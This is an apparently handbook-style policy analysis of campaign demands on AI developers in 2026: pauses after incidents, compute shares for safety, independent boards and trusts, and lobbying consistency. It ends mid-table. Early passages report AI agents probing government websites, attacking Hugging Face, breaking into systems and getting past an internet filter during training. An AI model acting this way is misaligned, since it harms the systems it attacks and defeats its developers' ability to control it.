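OpenAI described its summer pause in its post *Path to Astra* (2026), and Axios also reported details of it. Reuters reported the details of the August pause, and Anthropic described its pause in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that the chatbot incident on 20 September had prompted OpenAI's later pause. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

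Outsiders learned about these pauses mainly because the companies announced them. The public can't see inside a data centre to check whether a training run has stopped, or whether a run that continued was "aimed at deployment". Checking that a company has held back a product is much easier. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters, and anyone could see that the model wasn't on sale.

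These pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop work unless its rivals do too. Sinofsky was right that the companies could just stop, at least for some of their work and for a few weeks. Nobody knows whether either company would stop for six months while rivals caught up, and a two-week pause is poor evidence that it would.

OpenAI's August pause is the closest thing to a test of a pledge to pause at a set threshold, since the company had promised to halt development at the "critical" level until it could build better controls. To its credit, it paused before it was certain that its model Astra had reached that level. It then judged its own controls good enough, formally classed Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI may have been right about the controls, but it had billions of dollars at stake in the decision.

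### What a binding pledge would have added

A binding pledge probably wouldn't have made either company stop much sooner after it found out what its models had done. But it would have fixed the scope of the pause beforehand, so OpenAI couldn't have chosen which training to exempt. Above all, it would have given an outside judge a say in when to restart. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent in training got past its internet filter. That doesn't prove OpenAI restarted too early, because the safeguards it added might have prevented worse incidents. With a binding pledge, the judge would have had to examine those safeguards before training resumed, and the public would have known that someone without a stake in the launch had done so.

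The events of 2026 also suggest that an incident is a better trigger for a pause than a model's level of ability. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a threshold in biology, but nobody needed to interpret a test score to know that Hugging Face had been attacked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Incidents can therefore have a witness outside the company, but they won't always. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, which dated back to April, only at the end of July. A pause triggered by an incident also comes after some harm, so it can supplement a danger threshold but can't replace it.

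A company that knows it will lose weeks of training over an incident has a reason not to disclose it, much as Karnofsky found that thresholds created pressure to declare models safe. Campaigners could reduce that incentive by asking for a short automatic pause when a company reports an incident promptly and a much longer one when someone else reveals it.

A demand for a conditional pause might require a developer to stop training and using a model within 24 hours if the model reaches an outside computer system without permission, and not to restart until a named evaluator has confirmed in writing that the new safeguards work. The demand would be binding only if the developer gave the evaluator a contractual right to enforce it, or if a law imposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can stop after an incident, so they would mainly give up the right to decide alone when to restart.

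## Demands for a fixed share of compute, staff or spending

A company that refuses to stop training might still agree to put more resources into making its models safe. Campaigners can ask for a fixed share of its staff, spending or compute (the computing power that trains and runs models). This demand is attractive because it would take resources away from work that earns money, but it can be harder to check than it seems. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, and outsiders still can't tell whether it has kept it.

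### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system about as good as a human safety researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

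In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but its leadership routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

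The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In an August 2024 post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next*, Altman restated the pledge as at least 20 percent for "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI also told a group of US senators that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work throughout the company and that it was still keeping the pledge.

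The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, since it never promised the whole 20 percent to one team. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and it described work on misuse, bias and the safety of ChatGPT as separate. Under the 2024 version, OpenAI could count all of that work towards the 20 percent, including work it was already doing.

The pledge also had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI meant the last of these, it has until July 2027 to deliver, and the team's complaints in 2024 didn't prove a breach.

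### A share of what?

The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, but this limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post reported that the effort would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and a year later VentureBeat described the promise as at least 20 percent of the company's compute. Altman also left out the date when he restated the pledge.

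The difference is large for a company that grows quickly. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that its compute triples every year. A pledge of 20 percent of the compute held on the first day is then worth, after *t* years,

20% / 3ᵗ

of the total. After two years that is 20 / 9, or about 2.2 percent. If the company meant 5 percent a year, the share is a quarter of that.

| Time since the pledge | Total compute | "20% each year" | "5% a year" |
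|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 year | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 years | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 years | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even on the more generous reading, the company could put off the whole promise until the fourth year. It would then have to provide the equivalent of 20 percent of its original compute for four years, or all of it for 0.8 of a year. With 27 times as much compute, it could do that by giving safety researchers all its chips for about 11 days.

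Real growth may be slower or faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which compute doubles every six months, which would shrink the 20 percent to about 1.3 percent in two years.

A share of current compute avoids this problem because it grows with the company, but campaigners still have to say which compute they mean. At the start of Gan's scenario, a lab puts 50 percent of its compute into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The lab could truthfully advertise that safety gets 5 percent of all its compute or about 9 percent (5/55) of its research compute.

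Compute that belongs to business partners complicates the total further. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for this compute, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not. A share of "the compute we pay for" would therefore count those chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. The developer may also be unable to move these chips to research, so counting them could raise a target that it has to meet entirely from its other chips.

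### The call for one third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024, made a broader demand. It called on big technology companies and government funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use".

Bengio and colleagues argued that training bigger models with more compute can make them more capable but won't solve the main safety problems, which need dedicated research. Only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. More research might make progress because so few people had worked on many of these problems, though Bengio and colleagues admitted that nobody knew whether it could solve them in time.

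This is a good argument for spending much more on safety, but it doesn't explain why the share should be one third. They described the amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but a company that gave a third of its budget to safety and the rest to capabilities would spend twice as much on capabilities. The figure is best read as a judgement about priorities. On Gan's starting figures, a third of research compute would be about 18 percent of all compute, close to what many people thought OpenAI had promised.

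The list of research problems is also long, including understanding how models work inside, testing for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias, and building defences against cyberattacks and influence operations. All of these may deserve money, but a company that sells security software could reach one third by counting much of its ordinary product development, without hiring anyone to study how to control its own models.

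### What counts as safety work

A narrower list would help, but some research makes models both safer and more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. OpenAI listed this among its alignment techniques, but it also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and easier to sell. The automated safety researcher that the Superalignment team hoped to build could probably have done other AI research too.

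Gan points out that outsiders can detect and measure compute, and that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Separating safety research from capability research is harder. An inspector might confirm that a project used 10,000 chips for a week but be unable to tell which kind of research it was. Anthropic says its compute forms "a single, fungible pool", which it divides between research, customers and its own needs, so there may be no separate set of chips for safety research to count.

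A company with a target to meet has a reason to relabel borderline projects and to move people from safety work that doesn't count toward the target to work that does.

### What companies disclose about staff and money

For its July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked companies how many technical staff they had on teams that mainly do safety research. Of the five that answered the survey, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". It described that team's work as immediate product safety, such as filters and preventing users from getting around a model's rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas but gave no headcounts for them. FLI's reviewers found no evidence that xAI, which did not answer, had a meaningful safety team.

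FLI also counts published research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI. It excludes model cards and work aimed at making models more capable.

| Company | Safety staff reported to FLI | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Papers, January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No number | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | No number | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | No number | 12 | 9 | 5 |
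| Meta | No number | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Z.ai | "10+" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can check FLI's counts of published safety research, but they are a poor substitute for staff numbers. A paper may take two people a month or twenty people a year, and companies keep some safety work private. The only company that disclosed its headcount had published nothing that FLI counted.

The survey didn't ask about compute or total spending on safety. Companies do publish some of what they give away:

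- OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute.
- Google DeepMind has a safety research fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year.
- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to OpenAI, made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". It promised to invest at least the first $1 billion by March 2027.

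The last figure is far larger than the others, but it covers curing diseases as well as AI, and OpenAI didn't specify in its survey answer how much will go to safety research. None of the three figures shows what share of its research budget a developer spends on safety.

Without that baseline, campaigners can't tell whether demanding 10 percent would change anything, since the developer may already spend 12.

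### Whether more resources mean less risk

The Superalignment team's experience suggests that safety research can suffer from a lack of compute, but it doesn't show how much risk another thousand chips would remove. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate this for a lab whose AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in about 18 months. In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the lab keeps to its starting allocation. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance to 51 percent and reduces the services customers receive over that period by 11.5 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

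The model is useful mainly for showing what a bare percentage leaves out, especially who gives up the compute. Its results aren't forecasts, and they can't be evidence that safety research makes later AI systems less dangerous, because the model assumes that it does.

If customers give it up, they get slower or scarcer service, but capabilities advance on schedule. If capability research gives it up, progress slows. That allows more time for safety research before each new level of ability, though it also prolongs the danger at each level. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. Tripling safety's share from 5 to 15 percent by cutting capability research from 50 to 40 would then multiply the pace of progress by

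√(40 / 50) ≈ 0.89

or slow it by about 11 percent. A campaign that wants a slowdown as well as more safety research should therefore say that the compute has to come from capability research. Otherwise the company can take it from customers, or simply buy more chips.

Timing also matters because, in the model, safety knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that comes later. A pledge that lets a company leave most of the work to the fourth year therefore loses much of its value. A constant share does fairly well by comparison. Gan finds that little is lost by committing to one before knowing how safety research will turn out, unless safety work also advances capabilities, an overlap that also makes safety work hard to define.

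### Forms that someone could check

Campaigners can ask for something other than a percentage of the whole. The amounts below are only examples.

| Demand | What happens as the company grows | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A share, such as 10 percent of research compute each quarter | It grows too | An auditor who can see the records of what the chips did |
| A floor, such as 200 full-time safety researchers | It stays the same, so its share shrinks | An auditor with staff records, and roughly the staff themselves |
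| A ring-fenced budget, such as chips that only the safety team can assign | It depends on how the company sets the amount | The safety team |
| A payment to an outside fund, such as $50 million a year | It stays the same unless the agreement raises it | The fund, which can publish what it received |

Outsiders without access to the company can fully check only the payment to a fund. That money can support independent researchers, but it doesn't change how the developer divides its own chips. A floor avoids arguments about the total, though a company could still fill the 200 posts by changing job titles. Ring-fencing would have helped the Superalignment team most, because executives could not have turned down its requests one by one.

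A share or a floor also needs an audited definition of what counts towards it. The company would publish the definition, with examples of borderline projects, and an auditor would check a sample of projects against it each year. Anyone could criticise the definition, but they would have to trust the auditor on how the company applied it.

Some proposals from 2026 would set rules for the whole industry. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. The think tank IFP prefers a policy that would take effect only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. It would then encourage companies to move resources from that research to safety research or wider use of existing AI. This avoids imposing a quota before there is a clear need, but a company could respond by serving more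 customers without adding any safety research.

For a single company, a demand could combine a share with ring-fencing and an audit:

> Each quarter, we will give the safety teams listed below at least 10 percent of the compute we use for research and training. The teams will decide how to use it and can carry over what they don't need. Within 30 days of the quarter's end, the head of those teams will publish the share they received. Every year, an outside auditor will check the published figures and what the teams used the compute for.

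The carry-over addresses the objection that a small team might waste a large quota. Campaigners should first ask the company to publish its current share, so they can set the percentage above it. The head of the safety teams would also need protection from dismissal for reporting a shortfall, since Kahn's sources spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their stakes in the company. If OpenAI had accepted these terms in July 2023, its first figure would have been due at the end of October, almost seven months before the public learned that the team had been short of compute.

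## Demands for independent boards, trusts and nonprofit control

A governance demand asks a company to change who makes a decision, rather than to commit to a particular outcome. For example, the head of a safety team can publish figures showing that the team got less compute than the company promised, but can't order executives to make up the shortfall. A governance demand asks the company to give someone that authority. Similarly, "release no model before outsiders have tested it" sets a rule for releases, while "let a committee that doesn't answer to the chief executive approve each release" lets the committee judge each case.

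A company can set up an impressive committee and give it almost no power. Five questions help determine how much power such a body has.

| Power | What to ask | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who chooses the members, and whom can they dismiss? | Company charters and stock-market filings |
| Information | Do the members see test results themselves, or only what executives pass on? | The written terms show their rights, but only they know what they received |
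| Staff and budget | Can they hire their own experts? | Published accounts, or the members' word |
| Veto on release | Can they stop a model without anyone else's agreement? | The written terms, and any case in which they did it |
| Amendment | Who can take these powers away? | Charters, and any private agreements the company discloses |

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On paper, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. In November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. He returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

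The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they couldn't make investors keep investing or researchers keep working. The power to remove an executive is therefore much weaker if the people the company depends on side with the executive.

The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board could hold back a model. Firing Altman put the company's value of more than $80 billion at risk, whereas delaying a release by a month would cost staff much less, and some of them might support it. The crisis also doesn't show whether the directors were right, because they said they had lost confidence in Altman and didn't cite a particular dangerous model. They might have held out if they had given a more specific public reason or chosen a successor the staff accepted.

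Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring to Sam Altman's removal and return. The company's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI couldn't easily restructure over the objections of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Both attorneys general prompted OpenAI to agree in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider its stated public purpose.

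The detailed terms are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The main ones are:

- Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.
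- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors.
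- A San Francisco court settles disputes about the memorandum, which OpenAI can't end without the attorney general's consent.

These terms are binding because the attorney general can take OpenAI to court over them. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned over the restructuring, called the duty to put the mission first on safety "a critical foundational requirement". Campaigners can't enforce that duty, but they had identified two officials whose objection OpenAI needed to avoid.

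The committee has strong formal veto power, but the nonprofit does worse on the other questions. Only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. The others may sit on both boards and supervise their own decisions. Kolter sees the information executives give the company's directors, but he has no stated right to information the executives withhold from those directors.

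The nonprofit can also ask the company for free staff and services, and its board makes the final decision about what it reasonably needs. But those staff still depend on the company for their careers. The nonprofit has committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, so it could afford to hire its own investigators.

The nonprofit's board could also give up its controlling shares. Notice of a change of control would give the attorney general time to review the change and, if necessary, go to court.

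Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023 is an obvious counterexample, though his reinstatement days later supports Weissman's wider point.

In its 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. But this would leave the final decision to employees whom those leaders can fire. It might be safer to let the leaders keep this power but demand that they send every decision to overrule the group to Kolter's committee before release, along with the group's written objection.

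### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, which has no controlling nonprofit, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect and can remove four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and the company's stock-market filing. They do this through Class T stock, which carries no right to profits.

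Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Executives therefore can't simply replace a difficult trustee.

The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive or block a model themselves, so they would have to appoint directors willing to do it. Anthropic expected them to stay out of everyday decisions and focus on long-term issues, such as whether executives have good reason to test for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. After the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Campaigners might find that less reassuring, since they want someone to be able to overrule the chief executive in an emergency.

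The seven co-founders have a different special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters put to stockholders, including the election of the other three directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can decide how to cast that vote. If the founders' three directors vote together, they need only one of the trustees' four for a majority.

Anthropic's directors also have more legal freedom than OpenAI's to put financial interests ahead of safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they must balance stockholders' financial interests with the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. They have no stated duty to set financial interests aside when making decisions about safety.

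In its account of the Trust, Anthropic promises to notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Notice would help them resist a sale of the business, but it doesn't give them the right to see test results. The account also mentions no staff or budget for investigating a model.

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't say how large. The required majority would grow as the trustees gained power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the Trust's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, linked this increase to experience and the "increasing need for commitment". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company hadn't shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders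 disliked.

A blogger who got Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware wrote in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the charter's protections for the Trust "seem good", but admitted lacking the background to judge whether they were sufficient.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the newer filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the trustees are vulnerable to the kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board, when staff sided with their chief executive and threatened to leave. At Anthropic, such an alliance could win by a formal vote without making that threat.

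Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, but Anthropic later added Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for his background in law, governance and international affairs. That expertise is useful for dealing with governments or resisting a takeover. Trustees who have to judge whether a model is dangerous would also need technical advice, which should come from someone who doesn't work for the executives they oversee.

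### Developers without an independent body

Mark Zuckerberg holds Meta shares with extra votes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and no trust or nonprofit oversees him. Outsiders can put proposals to shareholders, but these have limited force against a founder with so many votes. For years, Meta resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An independent committee might have acted sooner, though it would have needed the power to overrule Zuckerberg.

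FLI couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of executives. It asked the company to appoint an executive risk officer, commission an independent audit and make clear who has the authority to decide.

For governance and accountability overall, FLI's reviewers gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four companies, including xAI, got an F. These grades are a poor guide to which company has the best board, because only one of the four indicators concerns company structure and the other three cover whistleblowing.

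*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found independent oversight largely absent from the twelve companies' frameworks. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0 percent, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. The frameworks also often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Because the study scored safety frameworks, not corporate charters, a company could have a stronger board than its score suggests. But staff who consult the framework during a dangerous test still need to know who can stop the work.

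### After a stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the trustees kept their right to elect a majority of the board. A fund that dislikes a delayed release can sell its shares but can't outvote the trustees or the founders. Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. That warning will make it harder for shareholders who lose money on such a delay to argue that they weren't told.

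The listing protected Anthropic from outside shareholders partly by giving insiders more power. Anthropic created the founders' 50.1 percent share immediately before the offering. The Trust was meant to make the board more independent, but because it controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, giving an executive a role in choosing directors.

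The founders would also lose a great deal if the share price fell. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Other employees can now see every day how a safety decision affects their savings, which could make them quicker to side with executives against the trustees, although staff who have sold their shares will have less reason to.

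Suppliers could put pressure on the board too. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute, with $69.8 billion due within a year. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover almost two years of payments at that rate, ignoring all other costs and income. The board could therefore delay a model for a few months without risking bankruptcy. A long halt would be much harder to afford, because most of the payments come later.

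OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. It is reportedly considering 2027, according to Khaleej Times. Under the California memorandum, the nonprofit must approve most new classes of shares that carry a vote on directors, so OpenAI could sell stock to the public without ending the nonprofit's control. The greater risk is that the nonprofit's board, most of whose members may also be company directors, agrees to give up that control to make the shares more attractive.

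Campaigners could ask the nonprofit to promise, before the listing, to keep its controlling shares for at least ten years. They could also ask the attorneys general to make that promise binding. OpenAI has more reason to agree while it needs regulators and investors to trust the structure than it will after the listing.

### Unforeseen dangers and invisible capture

The best reason to make governance demands is that rules cover only the dangers that people foresaw when writing them. When Anthropic's tests for biological risk were inconclusive, someone still had to decide what to do. Unlike a list of required tests, OpenAI's committee can respond to a warning that fits none of the company's thresholds.

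But the same freedom makes it hard to tell whether the members are doing their job. They may gradually adopt the views of the executives they supervise, who supply most of their information and may help choose the committee's next members. This is called capture, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. If a committee never blocks a release, it may be captured, or it may be so effective that executives fix problems before asking for its approval.

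Suppose an independent committee would publicly block one release in 20, a captured one would block none, and a campaigner thinks each kind equally likely. These figures are invented. After ten releases without a block, the chance that the committee is captured has risen only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 63%

It would take 43 such releases to reach 90 percent. By then the company might have released several generations of models.

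Campaigners can shorten the wait by asking for records as well as powers. After each major release, the committee could publish the date it received the test results, any changes it asked for, how its members voted and whether executives overruled safety staff. It could leave out details that would help an attacker. A captured committee could falsify the record, but staff who knew their objection had been left out could report that specific omission. Members should also be free to publish their reasons for resigning, and should have a few expert staff whom the company can't dismiss.

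Anthropic and OpenAI could grant all of this without changing who controls them, so it is a reasonable next demand on both. Campaigners could start by asking Google DeepMind who, other than an executive, can stop a release. If nobody can, they can demand a committee with that power, along with a written rule that executives can't dissolve it or replace its members while it is reviewing a model.

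## Demands that lobbying match stated safety positions

While a committee with a veto can hold back one company's model, lawmakers can set rules for every developer. Developers spend a lot of money trying to influence those rules. A company could promise outside audits in its safety framework while its lobbyists oppose a law that would require them. Some campaigners therefore ask companies to lobby for the safety measures they claim to believe in, or at least to stop lobbying against them.

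In its July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public-policy positions with their stated safety commitments. It didn't specify which positions or which commitments, so either company could say it had already complied. There are at least four more precise versions of the demand:

- Disclose all lobbying, including the trade groups the company pays and the amendments it requests.
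- Publish a position on each named bill, with reasons, before legislators vote on it.
- Stop opposing any rule that would require what the company has already pledged to do.
- Leave trade groups and political committees that oppose such rules.

The first two demands are easy for a company to meet. Anyone can check that it has published a list or a position, though not that the list is complete. The third is a substantive constraint, but outsiders can enforce it only against opposition they can see. The fourth is easier to check but may be harder for a company to accept, because a trade group that opposes an AI safety bill may also do useful work for the company on tax or copyright.

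### What outsiders can see

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. For July to September 2026, Anthropic reported $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, both company records, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. Anthropic listed bills and executive orders it had discussed with Congress and the White House. The subjects OpenAI listed included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and the oversight of AI safety. This shows that OpenAI talked to officials about safety oversight, but not whether it wanted more or less of it.

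Spending totals are a poor guide too. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million in the first half of the year. Over nine months, then, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.7 million, although in FLI's record up to June Anthropic had endorsed two state safety bills and OpenAI only one.

A signed letter on a bill is much better evidence, because the company has to take a side and give reasons. But companies also make requests in private. In August 2025, anonymous lobbyists told Bloomberg that technology companies were seeking a ten-year ban on state AI rules, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI, Meta и Google се съпротивляват на идеята за щатска регулация*. A company can also let a trade group write the letter and never say whether it agrees.

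Election spending is partly visible. Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, must name their donors, including executives who give their own money. But those personal gifts don't appear in the company's lobbying reports, and some political nonprofits can keep their donors secret. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, has a nonprofit arm that can run "issue ads" without naming its funders.

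### Where four developers stood

FLI recorded companies' positions on the main American proposals up to June 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. The RAISE Act is New York's frontier safety law, and SB 315 is Illinois's. Pre-emption means a federal law that overrides state laws.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
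|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Criticised it, helped reshape it, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | No public stance | A trade group opposed it | No public stance |
| RAISE Act (2025) | None recorded | None recorded | Trade groups opposed it | Opposed it through three groups |
| SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | A trade group opposed it | A trade group opposed it |
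| Pre-emption (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Warned that state rules could hinder innovation | Supported |

OpenAI has changed its position most. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, the company urged Governor Newsom to avoid duplicating existing rules elsewhere. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the EU's code of practice already created requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California". A year later, the company publicly backed SB 53 and asked California to add to the law, though an expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive.

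On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress to require common tests, independent assessments and incident reports from the few laboratories building the most capable systems. He wrote that OpenAI will support state laws until Congress acts, and he endorsed four Californian bills. These cover organisations that assess AI risks, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and the screening of synthetic gene orders. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

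This is a real shift for a company that opposed SB 1047, but it was a smaller concession because all four bills had already passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but FLI found no public stance on SB 53 and recorded none on the RAISE Act. OpenAI may mean that it supported them after they passed. Support helps a bill most while legislators can still reject it, so a demand for published positions needs a deadline before the vote.

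At Google, the gap is mainly between what its AI leaders say and what its trade groups lobby for. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has said that AI "can and should be regulated". TechNet, which represents Google, opposed SB 53 partly because developers' disclosures and reports could expose trade secrets. Yet Google had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and report on its models' risks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 315. It also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, which he signed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Google may disagree with some of these positions, but the public would know only if Google said so.

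FLI didn't ask Meta to align its lobbying with its commitments, although Meta's record on these bills is about as bad as Google's. Meta's leaders have long played down extreme risks, so its lobbying contradicts less of what they say. This is a serious weakness in the demand, because a company can meet it by promising less, and a campaign that attacks only hypocrisy gives it a reason to. It is safer to tie the demand to pledges the company had made by a fixed date, such as the Seoul commitments, which Meta also signed.

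### Money for and against regulation

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who favour light federal regulation. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

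NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals after the November elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
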